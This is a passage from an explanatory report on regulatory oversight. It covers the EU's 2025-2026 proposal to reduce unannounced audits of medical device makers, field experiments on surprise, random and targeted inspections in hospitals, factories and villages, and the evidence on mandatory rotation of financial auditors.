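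The 2013 Recommendation set a minimum number of unannounced audits for every maker, with extra visits where there was reason for concern. The 2025 proposal keeps the extra visits but removes the minimum.

### Where the suspicion would come from

Notified bodies that visit only when they suspect a problem need good information, but the same proposal would give them less of it. National authorities record about 144,000 serious incidents with medical devices a year, and notified bodies evaluate about 83 per cent of the reports. The European Commission wants them to assess only incidents that lead to a corrective action such as a recall, incidents that seriously threaten public health, and cases where an authority asks for help. They would also stop routinely evaluating the safety reports that makers compile about devices in use. Makers of the higher-risk devices would update these reports every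 two years instead of every year.

The Commission has a reasonable answer to part of this concern. National authorities would still review every serious incident, notified bodies could still ask for a safety report when they had grounds to, and two organisations would no longer have to read the same papers. But the authorities would hold much of the information, while the notified bodies would decide whether to carry out unannounced audits. The reform would work only if the authorities passed on their suspicions quickly.

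*Euro Roundup*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports that a trade group has asked for notified bodies to have access to Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices. The group argues that the bodies need it to carry out the risk-based oversight in the proposal.

Even full access would reveal only reported problems, and surgeons reported few of PIP's ruptured implants. A rule that relies on suspicion would have given TÜV Rheinland little reason to audit PIP unannounced, unless its auditors had compared PIP's gel purchases with the number of implants. They would have had to do this at an announced audit, and the proposal would make those rarer for companies with a good record.

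For-cause visits are also awkward for the certifier. A client has little reason to take a routine surprise visit as an accusation, because every client gets one. If certifiers visit only on suspicion, a paying client that gets a visit knows its certifier doubts it. A certifier that fears losing the client may wait for stronger evidence, or give short notice of the visit because that seems more polite.

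### Objections and the votes of 2026

Certifiers have opposed the change. In its statement *Medizinprodukte*, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies, called the proposal a danger to patients. It objected to the far-reaching abolition of unannounced audits and the reduction in other checks, and it headed the statement with the charge that the Commission was giving up the precautionary principle.

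The association's members earn fees from these audits, so they have a reason to defend them whether or not they work. However, the certifiers have far more money at stake in the file reviews, which the reform would also cut. Device makers have a reason to oppose the audits, and they supplied much of the data on what the audits cost. Neither side's interest is evidence of whether the audits are worthwhile, but the certifiers could strengthen their case by publishing what they have found in the audits.

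In a progress report of 5 June 2026, the Council of the European Union recorded that member states' delegations welcomed the proposed reform and supported its aims, which include simpler rules and more uniform practice among notified bodies. The delegations still wanted to refine the text before agreeing on a common position.

The European Parliament's public health committee also kept most of the Commission's plan but proposed some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December.

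The national health ministers then agreed on their own position, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position* reported, and the Council adopted it on 8 December 2026. In *Medizinprodukte*, a further statement issued that day, the TÜV-Verband welcomed some progress but warned that fewer independent checks would leave gaps in safety. Its reaction suggests that the governments, like the Commission, want lighter oversight.

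The TÜV-Verband also proposed rewarding makers that have demonstrated high quality and safety with fewer checks and lower costs, instead of lowering the requirements for everyone. This is closer to the Commission's thinking than the dispute suggests, since both would let a good record reduce the number of checks. Both leave the difficulty of deciding how a maker earns that record. One solution would be to start every maker with the same yearly chance of a surprise visit and lower it after each clean one, without ever letting it fall to zero. This would save honest companies money without rewarding those that had only prepared well for announced audits.

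Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. Until a new regulation applies, notified bodies must visit each maker unannounced at least once in every five-year cycle.

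## Experiments on surprise visits, random selection and re-checking

The dispute over the EU's device rules has mostly been about what surprise visits cost. Experiments can test whether such visits uncover more problems, and researchers have run several in other fields, including hospitals, textile factories and village roads. Some compared visits with and without warning. Others kept the warning and varied who paid the auditor, how likely an audit was, or whether anyone checked the auditor's work.

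### Danish hospitals with and without warning

From 2010, a national institute accredited every Danish hospital through announced surveys every three years, with another visit halfway between surveys. Doctors complained that preparing for the surveyors took time away from patients. In 2014 the institute decided to pay for a trial to find out whether it should stop announcing the surveys.

Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. The other seven of the country's 30 public hospitals declined to take part. All 23 received the date of a meeting at which the surveyors would report to management, and all had reason to think that the survey would take up the two days before it. The announced surveys took place on those two days, but the surveyors arrived at the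 other hospitals about three months earlier. Teams of a doctor and a nurse checked departments against 113 indicators covering the organisation, the patient's path through the hospital, and safety.

The hospitals met the standards in 96.5 per cent of the 16,202 assessments when they had notice and in 96.0 per cent when they did not. Ehlers and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.5 points more non-compliance in the surprised hospitals to 1.3 points less. There was also no clear difference on six safety standards where a failure can lose a hospital its full accreditation, and every hospital had a perfect score on two others.

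The researchers had expected surprise to double non-compliance, from 5 to 10 per cent. The interval excludes an effect of that size but not a smaller one. The surprised hospitals failed 4.0 per cent of assessments and the others 3.5 per cent, a failure rate 13 per cent higher. An effect as small as the 7.75 per cent that Makofske found among food businesses in Los Angeles would have changed the Danish failure rate by about a quarter of a percentage point, far too little for a trial of 23 hospitals to detect. Assessments from the same hospital also resemble each other, so they provided less information than the same number of independent assessments would have. The correlation within hospitals was 0.11, while the researchers had planned for 0.01.

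A more serious limit is that the announced group had little reason to prepare, because the institute had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation. Managers who already resented the paperwork may have done nothing, although Ehlers and colleagues could not confirm that any had. Hospitals in the unannounced group knew that surveyors were coming within months and may have started to prepare. Both would shrink the difference that the trial was meant to measure. The trial is therefore weak evidence about a company that could lose its certificate and has something to hide.

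The surveyors found the unannounced visits no more inconvenient than the announced ones, and staff reacted well to them. A surprise survey may still be the better choice if it finds as much as an announced one and the hospital spends less time preparing.

### How inspectors change what they see

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, switched to unannounced surveys in 2006. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared 244,787 admissions during survey weeks with 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and after. The data came from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 and covered patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans.

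Of the patients admitted in a survey week, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). This means roughly 290 fewer deaths among patients admitted in survey weeks, though the true number could be between about 25 and 540. At major teaching hospitals the death rate fell further, from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. The researchers also shuffled the survey dates 1,000 times to test how often chance would produce such a drop. The real drop was larger than 99.5 per cent of the shuffled ones.

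Nobody knows what caused the improvement. It faded soon after the surveyors left, according to *Under Scrutiny*, Miller's account from Harvard Medical School. Infections caught in hospital did not become rarer, nor did most of the other problems that surveyors look for. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses were more attentive in general because the surveyors were watching.

Every visit in this study was unannounced, so the study does not measure what surprise adds. But it suggests one reason why the Danish trial found so little. Staff who become more careful when surveyors walk in do not show them an ordinary day, even if the staff had no chance to prepare. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by concentrating on evidence that existed before the visit, such as records, stocks of materials and finished products.

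Without waiting for better evidence, Australia has required its hospitals since July 2023 to accept assessments at short notice, for example 48 hours. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026) describes how hospitals given longer notice can, for example, put their most compliant staff on duty and plan the timetable so that assessors miss the weak spots. A hospital could still change a staff rota in 48 hours. Scanlan and colleagues are now studying two Queensland hospitals, using safety data from the 12 months before their first short-notice assessment and the six months after it. The study has no comparison hospitals, so it will be hard to separate the effect of short notice from that of anything else that changes in those 18 months.

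Drug factories are a closer comparison to medical device makers, and they have sometimes had much longer notice of inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually inspects American plants without warning, but for years it gave most foreign plants advance notice, sometimes as much as 12 weeks. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised the concern that plants could use this time to fix problems before inspectors arrived. The FDA tried unannounced inspections in India, and in May 2025 it said it would do more of them abroad.

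Twelve weeks is enough to repair equipment, retrain staff and rewrite records, so the case for unannounced inspections is much stronger here than in a Danish hospital ward. But if unannounced inspections found problems more often, that would not by itself prove that surprise works, since the FDA may reserve them for the plants it trusts least. To measure the effect of surprise, the agency would have to choose at random which of its planned inspections to announce.

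### Re-checking the auditors in Gujarat

Unannounced visits don't stop an auditor from seeing a violation and leaving it out of the report. This problem was widespread in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's more polluting factories had needed a yearly environmental audit from a private firm, which they chose and paid. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent their report to the factory and the state regulator.

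The system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then around $480) for an audit, while the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

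Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. By lot, 240 stayed in the usual system and 233 entered a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
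- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made back-checks on a random 20 per cent of the readings. A back-check is a repeat measurement by a second party to test whether the first auditor reported truthfully. The colleges came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
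- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

A back-check rate of 20 per cent is effective because each auditor makes many visits that could be checked. If an auditor invents the readings from ten visits, and each visit has an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one is checked is about 89 per cent. A regulator trying to catch one fraudulent manufacturer does not have these repeated chances.

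Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants in the usual system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The pattern was clearest for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors in the usual system reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit, but 59 per cent were above it in the back-checks. The invented readings tended to be just below the limit, so they showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

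| Dust readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the usual system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new system reduced this by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the reduction.

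About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the new system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, however. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the estimated reduction falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings count for less. Plants slightly above the limit probably improved little because they had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of those against plants less than one and a half times over.

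Plants in both groups knew the dates of the auditors' visits in advance and could run their filters harder on the day. Only the back-checks were unannounced, and they were mainly meant to check the auditors.

### Which of the four changes mattered

Every plant in the new system got all four changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants, too few plants per group for a clear result. Some combinations would also have made little sense. A flat fee from a central pool does not stop a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor if it can still choose one. Back-checks are weaker if a reputation for leniency still brings in clients. An auditor whom nobody checks can take the higher fee and still accept a bribe.

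When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system. This suggests that the pay mattered, but it was not randomly assigned, and something else may have changed at the start of that year. There is also tentative evidence that the back-checks worked. When the colleges began to measure pollution at plants in the usual system, audit firms became more accurate if one of their clients there had recently been re-checked. They had apparently realised that false reports in that system could now be caught.

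A reform that copies only the cheapest of these changes may therefore achieve much less. Critics of auditors' lack of independence tend to recommend payment from a common pool, but the Gujarat experiment does not show that this works alone. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole package cost society about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They also warn that the effect could weaken over time if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* that the regulator was changing its audit rules in response to the findings.

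In every market the researchers knew of in 2013, audited companies hired their auditors directly, though South Korea has since begun to assign auditors to listed companies for part of the time. The researchers thought complex work, such as financial auditing, might need assignments of more than a year, because an auditor has to learn the client's books.

### Audits that Indonesian villages knew were coming

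An audit can also deter cheating when people know its date, or at least know that it will happen. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. Government auditors normally visited about 4 per cent of such projects. Olken arranged for 283 of the villages to learn, before construction began, that they were certain to be audited. The auditors would read out their findings at a public village meeting.

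To measure theft, Olken compared each village's accounts with an independent estimate of what its road had cost, and counted the difference as missing money. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and the team asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some material is always lost even in honest construction, so Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much.

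In villages with the usual low chance of an audit, about 28 per cent of spending on the roads was missing. Making an audit certain reduced this share by about eight percentage points. Most versions of the estimate are similar, but one that compares only villages in the same district and stage of the programme gives a fall of less than five points for the road alone, which could be due to chance. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, since villages that auditors also visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for their audit.

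Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors were competent enough, since the villages whose paperwork they rated worst also tended to have the most money missing. But their findings were mostly about procedure. Half of the villages had not kept the daily ledger properly, and 38 per cent had not followed the rules on tenders. Such findings are embarrassing but do not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Missing spending fell to an estimated 6 per cent in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report.

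Some of the cheating may also have changed form. The auditors did not check who was hired for the project, and more jobs went to relatives of the officials in charge. These relatives may have been better workers, but a predictable list of checks gives people an incentive to cheat in ways the list does not cover.

Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor officials by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but this had little effect on the total amount missing. Villagers monitored wages, which were paid to them, more effectively than they monitored gravel.

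### Random visits and targeted visits

Olken raised the chance of an audit from almost nothing to certainty. A second experiment in Gujarat, run alongside the one on private audits, increased government inspections of factories that inspectors already knew. J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, reports that the chosen plants got one guaranteed extra inspection and then a 66 per cent chance of another in each of the next three quarters. Recently retired inspectors made many of these visits, and the average number of inspections per plant rose from about two to four a year, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research.

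The plants improved their compliance only slightly. Inspectors cited them for twice as many violations, but the regulator did not impose more penalties, according to the data description in *Replication Data for: The Value of Regulatory Discretion*.

This is probably because the regulator was already choosing its targets well. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that the regulator normally inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model based on the experiment, they calculated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. Random inspections usually went to plants whose violations were too small for the regulator to punish.

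This is good evidence for using suspicion to direct inspectors, and it supports part of the European Commission's case for visiting device makers only for cause. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 makers cheat, and that 100 makers show warning signs, including ten of the cheats. If a visit to a cheat has a 50% chance of exposing it, 100 visits to the suspicious makers would expose five cheats on average, while 100 random visits would expose one. The gap would widen with better warning signs and disappear if the signs were worthless.

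But the ten cheats without warning signs would never get a visit. Gujarat's regulator targeted its visits less narrowly. In the year before the audit experiment, its inspectors visited nearly four in five of the plants whose auditors later filed reports in the experiment. The regulator could target the dirtiest plants because it visited most of them and measured their pollution.

Even with all this contact, Duflo and colleagues judged that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Random visits can supply some of this information by showing how common violations are among companies that look clean, but they do so slowly. In the example, 900 makers show no warning signs and ten of them cheat, so 50 random visits among them would have only about a one in four chance of exposing a cheat.

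The threefold advantage also depends on what the regulator did after each visit. Random inspections produced extra citations for violations, but these seldom led to a penalty, so the plants had little reason to respond. Random visits would have been worth more if the regulator had penalized moderate violations heavily. The Gujarat results therefore show that targeted visits beat random ones where officials know their worst offenders and punish hardly anyone else. Random visits might still deter a well-hidden fraud such as the one at PIP, where a single proven violation would have closed the factory.

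### Why notice matters in some places and not in others

The Indonesian audits reduced theft even though they were announced in advance, because a road built too thin would still be too thin when the auditors arrived. A village could tidy its accounts before then, but it could not easily add the gravel it had never bought. By contrast, a nurse can start washing her hands more carefully as soon as an inspector appears, in which case even a surprise visit will not show her usual practice.

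Surprise visits help catch faults that a company can hide within the notice period but not in the first few minutes of a visit. Danish hospitals may have had few such faults. Some indicators depended on how staff behaved in front of the surveyors, which staff could correct at once, and others depended on routines that a hospital could not rebuild in a few months. A drug plant with 12 weeks' notice has time to hide much more. A certifier of medical devices that can make only a few surprise visits should use them to inspect storerooms and production lines, and check suppliers' sales records in an announced audit.

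The studies also differed in the consequences of a finding. Under the deterrence condition, a better chance of detection does little if the penalty is close to zero. Results in the Danish trial had no consequences, and most of the extra citations in Gujarat carried almost no penalty. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat and the village heads facing an election had more to lose, and they responded.

Severe penalties are not enough if officials hardly ever use them. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, but rarely did so for a moderate violation. A certifier whose only serious sanction is to withdraw the certificate will likewise hesitate to shut a company out of the market over a moderate fault. It therefore also needs smaller penalties that it is willing to impose, such as an extra audit at the company's expense.

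## Mandatory rotation of financial auditors

Private environmental auditors in Gujarat had to stop auditing a factory after three years, yet many still filed false reports, so a time limit alone doesn't keep auditors honest. Lawmakers have still relied on time limits for the firms that audit company accounts, and most of the evidence on rotation comes from financial auditing.

A financial auditor checks whether a company's financial statements give a true and fair view of its finances. The company's managers often influence the choice of auditor, and rotation limits the time an auditor has to grow close to them.

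### Changing the partner or changing the firm

When only the partner leading the audit changes, a colleague from the same firm takes over, and most of the staff, methods and files stay. A replacement firm brings its own staff and methods and has to learn how the client works.

Since June 2016, European Union Regulation 537/2014 has required rotation of both the main audit partners and the audit firm at "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. The partners must leave an audit after at most seven years and stay away for three. The firm must leave after at most ten years and stay away for four.

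An audit firm can stay well beyond the ten-year limit. A member state may allow up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender after the first ten, and the existing auditor can win that tender. It may allow up to 24 years if the company appoints a further audit firm and the firms issue a joint report. The national supervisor can then add up to two years in exceptional cases. Member states may also set a limit shorter than ten years.

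Other provisions make the limit harder to evade. If two audit firms merge, the years each spent with the client count towards the limit. Under guidelines from the CEAOB, the EU's committee of national audit supervisors, a break of less than four years does not reset the count. The outgoing firm must also give its successor access to the reports it made to the company's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the audit.

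The law gave extra time to companies that had kept the same auditor for many years. Those that had used the same firm for at least 20 years when the law came into force in 2014 could keep it until 2020, and those with 11 to 19 years could keep it until 2023, according to *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (de Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld, 2020). Studies that end before 2023 therefore miss many of the auditor changes that the law was meant to force.

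### Why the United States stopped at partners

*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) dates American partner rotation to 1978, when the profession adopted a limit of seven years. Accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which cut the limit to five years. The Act did not require companies to change audit firms, but it ordered the Government Accountability Office to study the idea. The office reported in 2003 that firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, given its cost and the loss of knowledge about the client. WorldCom's court-appointed monitor required the company to change audit firms every ten years, according to Cooley's *PCAOB Nixes Mandatory Auditor Rotation*.

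The idea returned in August 2011, when the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, issued a paper to seek comments on firm rotation. The board's chairman, James Doty, said that any serious discussion had to address the "fundamental conflict" of the client paying the auditor. In the paper, which was not a draft rule, the board asked, among other things, whether a limit should apply only to the largest companies, or only to relationships longer than ten years.

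The board received 684 letters, and most opposed the idea. In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid the board from requiring firm rotation. The bill did not become law, but in February 2014 Doty said the board had no active project on term limits, as reported in NYSSCPA's *PCAOB chair says board won’t push on audit rotation*. The EU adopted its ten-year limit that same year.

### What a new auditor gains and loses

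In 1981 the economist Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounts and reports it. This definition helps explain the disagreement, because rotation can make one of these two events more likely and the other less likely.

Suppose a long-serving auditor has a 60 per cent chance of discovering a certain false entry, but reports only half of what it discovers. Investors then have a 30 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.5) of learning of the entry. A new auditor who knows the business less well might have only a 45 per cent chance of discovering it. If the new auditor reports 80 per cent of what it finds, investors' chance rises to 36 per cent, so the rotation was worthwhile. If it reports only 60 per cent, their chance falls to 27 per cent.

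Supporters of rotation also think new auditors may discover more. A long-serving auditor tends to repeat last year's tests, and managers who know those tests can put false entries where the auditor doesn't look. A new partner from the same firm brings some fresh judgement but may hesitate to criticise a colleague's earlier work, whereas a new firm has less reason to protect the old one.

A time limit also reduces what the auditor loses by reporting fraud. In the earlier example, a certifier would lose a client worth €100,000 by reporting a fraud, but faced only €50,000 in expected damages by missing it. Suppose the €100,000 represents five more years of profit at €20,000 a year. If a time limit leaves only two years, the client is worth €40,000, and reporting the fraud becomes the cheaper choice. This works only if the auditor has nothing else to gain from the company, such as consulting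 work after the audit ends.

The same deadline gives the auditor less reason to learn about the client. If studying a new part of the business costs €30,000 and saves €10,000 of work each year afterwards, it takes three years to pay for itself, so an auditor with two years left has no financial reason to do it. Critics therefore expect a "lame duck" period, in which the outgoing auditor does only what it must. Supporters expect the outgoing auditor to take more care, because it knows a successor will soon examine its work and may fear embarrassment.

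### Parmalat and Wirecard

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, but the rule did not prevent the collapse of the dairy company Parmalat in December 2003. Grant Thornton's Italian firm reached the term limit in 1999 and handed the parent company's audit to Deloitte, but it kept auditing Bonlat, a Cayman Islands subsidiary. Bonlat claimed to have about €3.95 billion at Bank of America, in an account that the bank said did not exist.

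The new firm audited the group, but the old one still audited the subsidiary where the false balance was. The case is therefore a poor test of complete firm rotation. It does show that a rotation rule has to cover the whole group, which the current EU rule doesn't clearly do. An outgoing firm and its network within the EU may not audit "the same public-interest entity" for four years. A Cayman subsidiary is not normally such an entity, and a network member outside the EU could audit it. Most of the companies examined in the European Commission's *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022) preferred to use one audit firm for the whole group, so a new group auditor often takes over the subsidiaries too, but this is the company's choice.

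Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported in bank accounts probably did not exist. EY had audited it for about a decade. In 2021 Germany abolished the extensions that had let companies keep the same audit firm beyond ten years, and cut the limit for individual partners from seven years to five. The ten-year limit would have forced Wirecard to replace EY only around the time the fraud came out. The shorter limit for partners could have helped earlier, if a new partner had been willing to question the firm's previous work.

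Both companies reported money that they did not have. An auditor can test a bank balance by asking the bank directly, without letting the client handle the request or the reply. A firm can do this as well in its tenth year with a client as in its first, so rotation helps only if a new firm is more likely to insist on this check.

### How researchers measure audit quality

Researchers can't see what an auditor discovered and kept quiet about, so they rely on indirect measures. One is the restatement, a company's correction to accounts it has already published. A restatement shows that the earlier audit missed something, but it may also show that the current audit is good. In the United States, Laurion and colleagues found that companies announced more restatements after a change of partner, although misstatements had not become more common. The new partners may have been finding their predecessors'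 mistakes, so counting restatements as failures would wrongly make them look worse.

The most common measures use accruals, which are entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash payment. A sale on credit is one example. Managers have some freedom in estimating accruals, and can use it to make profits look better. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, use a simple version based on working capital, which here means stock, unpaid customer bills and similar items, minus short-term debts to suppliers and others. It excludes cash and bank loans. Abnormal working capital is

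|WCₜ − WCₜ₋₁ × Sₜ / Sₜ₋₁|

where WC is working capital, S is sales and t is the year. The formula assumes that working capital should grow in line with sales, and treats any departure from this as suspicious. If a company had €20 million of working capital last year and its sales grew by 10 per cent, the formula predicts €22 million. If it reports €30 million, €8 million is abnormal. For a company with total assets of €200 million, that is 4 per cent of assets, close to the median of 4.2 per cent in the Italian sample.

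An honest company can easily produce such a figure by building up stock before it launches a product. A dishonest company can also avoid one, since the formula excludes cash and a false bank balance like those at Parmalat and Wirecard need not show up. Horton and colleagues also use two more refined measures that compare accruals with cash flows and unpaid customer bills with sales. These solve part of the problem, but they still measure the company's accounts rather than the auditor's work.

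Inspection findings are a more direct measure of the audit itself, because a supervisor's staff read the auditor's files and check whether it did enough work. An international survey cited by de Jong and colleagues found problems in 40 per cent of inspected audits. But EU law requires supervisors to plan inspections according to risk, so the inspected audits, like factories visited for cause, are not a representative sample. Researchers also seldom see the results for individual clients.

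Many studies have a further weakness, because they compare companies that have had the same auditor for a long time with companies that recently chose to change, rather than with companies that were forced to. A company may change auditors because it is in financial trouble or because the old auditor objected to its accounts. Its accounts may then look worse in the new auditor's first years for reasons that have little to do with the auditor's experience.

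### What 128 studies add up to

Florio collected 128 studies published between 2000 and 2022. Of these, 43 were favourable to rotation, 41 were unfavourable, 33 found no clear effect, and 11 had mixed results for the two kinds of rotation. The 92 studies of audit quality split almost as evenly, with 32 favourable and 29 unfavourable.

A count like this gives a survey of 21 people the same weight as an analysis of 87,000 company-years, so the near tie is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Of the 80 studies that dealt only with firm rotation, 52 came from countries that had never required it, including 26 from the United States. These were more often negative, and many compared long and short auditor-client relationships. Studies of actual rotation in Brazil, Italy, Nigeria and Turkey found no harm to audit quality, and more of them found a benefit than found no effect.

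Indonesia and South Korea both tried mandatory firm rotation and gave it up. Florio's review cites studies from each country that found lower audit quality under the rule, though other Korean research found no effect or an improvement. Because countries choose whether to adopt and keep the rule, those that keep it may be the ones where it works best. Florio reasonably concludes that no single rule suits every country, but nobody has yet explained which features of a country determine whether rotation works.

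Some evidence suggests that rotation goes better than people expect. Before South Africa made firm rotation compulsory, auditors and company directors warned of high costs. In later interviews, heads of audit committees whose companies had changed firms early reported larger benefits and a smaller loss of knowledge than they had expected. These companies had volunteered, though, so they may have been better prepared than the rest.

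### A new partner in Italy, a new firm across Europe

Italy added partner rotation to its existing audit firm rotation in 2006, which allowed Horton and colleagues to compare the two. Their sample of 227 listed companies from 2006 to 2012 included 76 forced changes of firm and 74 forced changes of partner within the same firm. Since a new firm always brings a new partner, they estimated the effect of a new partner and the additional effect of a new firm.

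Measures of abnormal accruals and revenues fell by 26 to 36 per cent when a new partner took over. There was no further improvement when the firm changed as well. The researchers also looked at how closely a company's share price followed its reported profits, as a sign of whether investors trusted the figures. The link became stronger with a new partner and weaker with a new firm, but neither result held when they compared only the year of the change with the year before.

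One interpretation is that firm rotation is unnecessary where partners already rotate, because the new firm's ignorance of the client cancels out the benefit of its independence. Another is that partner rotation works in Italy only because firms rotate too. A partner who knows that a rival firm will soon inspect the files has a reason to correct a colleague's mistakes now. Horton and colleagues could not test this, since Italy has never had partner rotation alone. The United States does have partner rotation alone, and Gipper and colleagues found little benefit from it there. That fits the second interpretation, although the two countries differ in many other ways. However, Horton and colleagues found no improvement in the last year before a change of firm, which counts against it because fear of a successor should be greatest then.

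Federsel's *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* used a different measure and found nearly the reverse. Since 2017, auditors of public-interest entities in the EU have had to describe in their reports the "key audit matters", the issues that mattered most in the audit, typically ones such as the value of a recently acquired business or the timing of sales. The study compared these matters from one year to the next in 6,103 annual reports from 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022.

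| Average per audit report | No change | New partner | New firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key audit matters | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| New since last year | 0.53 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Dropped since last year | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.12 |

After allowing for differences between the companies, Federsel estimated that a new firm raised the share of new matters by 18.2 percentage points, and a new partner by only 2.9 points. The effect of a new firm lasted only through its first year. A study from South Africa had also found that the matters changed with a new firm but not with a new partner.

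This is good evidence that a new firm sees the client differently, but not that it notices more. The total number of matters hardly rose, because the new firms also dropped more of the old ones. Some of the dropped matters may have been unimportant, while others may have been risks that the previous auditor understood better. Firms may also describe the same problem under different headings.

The two studies can both be right. A new firm may examine different parts of the accounts without making the company's estimates more cautious, and a new partner in the same firm may question those estimates without changing the list of topics. Neither study measured whether the auditors caught more false accounts. Still, the European results weaken the claim that partner rotation gives as fresh a look as firm rotation, and the Italian results weaken the claim that a fresh look necessarily leads to better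 accounts.

### The first year and the last

The Netherlands planned to introduce its own audit firm rotation rule before the EU did. It dropped the plan in 2015, but by then many companies had already changed audit firms in preparation. De Jong and colleagues found that 74 of 114 Dutch listed companies changed audit firms at least once in the financial years 2012 to 2016.

The study is best known for warning that first-year audits contain more errors, but it surveyed opinions and did not count actual errors. Of about 170 auditors, company representatives, investors and others who answered the question, 57 per cent agreed that the risk of errors was higher in the first year, and 18 per cent disagreed. Auditors of public-interest entities agreed less than the other respondents, so the result doesn't simply reflect audit firms' dislike of losing clients. Two thirds of respondents still wanted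 a maximum term.

The auditors' own reports also show that the first year is difficult. In at least 17 of the first-year audits, the auditor listed the change of firm as a key audit matter, usually because the new firm had to get to know the company and its controls. One respondent thought that in a nine-year term, an auditor needs the first three years to understand a client properly, works well for the next four, and is affected by its coming departure in the last two.

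New auditors may also have a smaller budget for this extra work. Audit fees in the AEX index, the 25 largest companies on the Amsterdam exchange, fell by an average of 9.4 per cent in the first year after a change of auditor, while fees at other listed companies rose by 16.3 per cent. Audit firms apparently gave discounts to win prestigious clients. A lower fee might mean fewer hours of work, although a firm can also accept a loss in the first year and hope to recover it later.

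De Jong and colleagues also searched the annual reports for seven possible signs of a strict auditor, such as a critical audit opinion or a late publication date. Only one of these was related to rotation. In an audit firm's last year before rotation, companies had an estimated chance of about 7 per cent of issuing a profit warning or writing down the value of their assets, compared with 17 per cent in an ordinary year. This could mean that departing auditors put less pressure on managers.

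However, this is weak evidence of a lame-duck period. The researchers made 21 comparisons, testing seven signs in three kinds of year, so chance alone would produce about one result this strong. There was also almost the same drop in the new firm's first year, just short of statistical significance, which lame-duck auditors can't explain.

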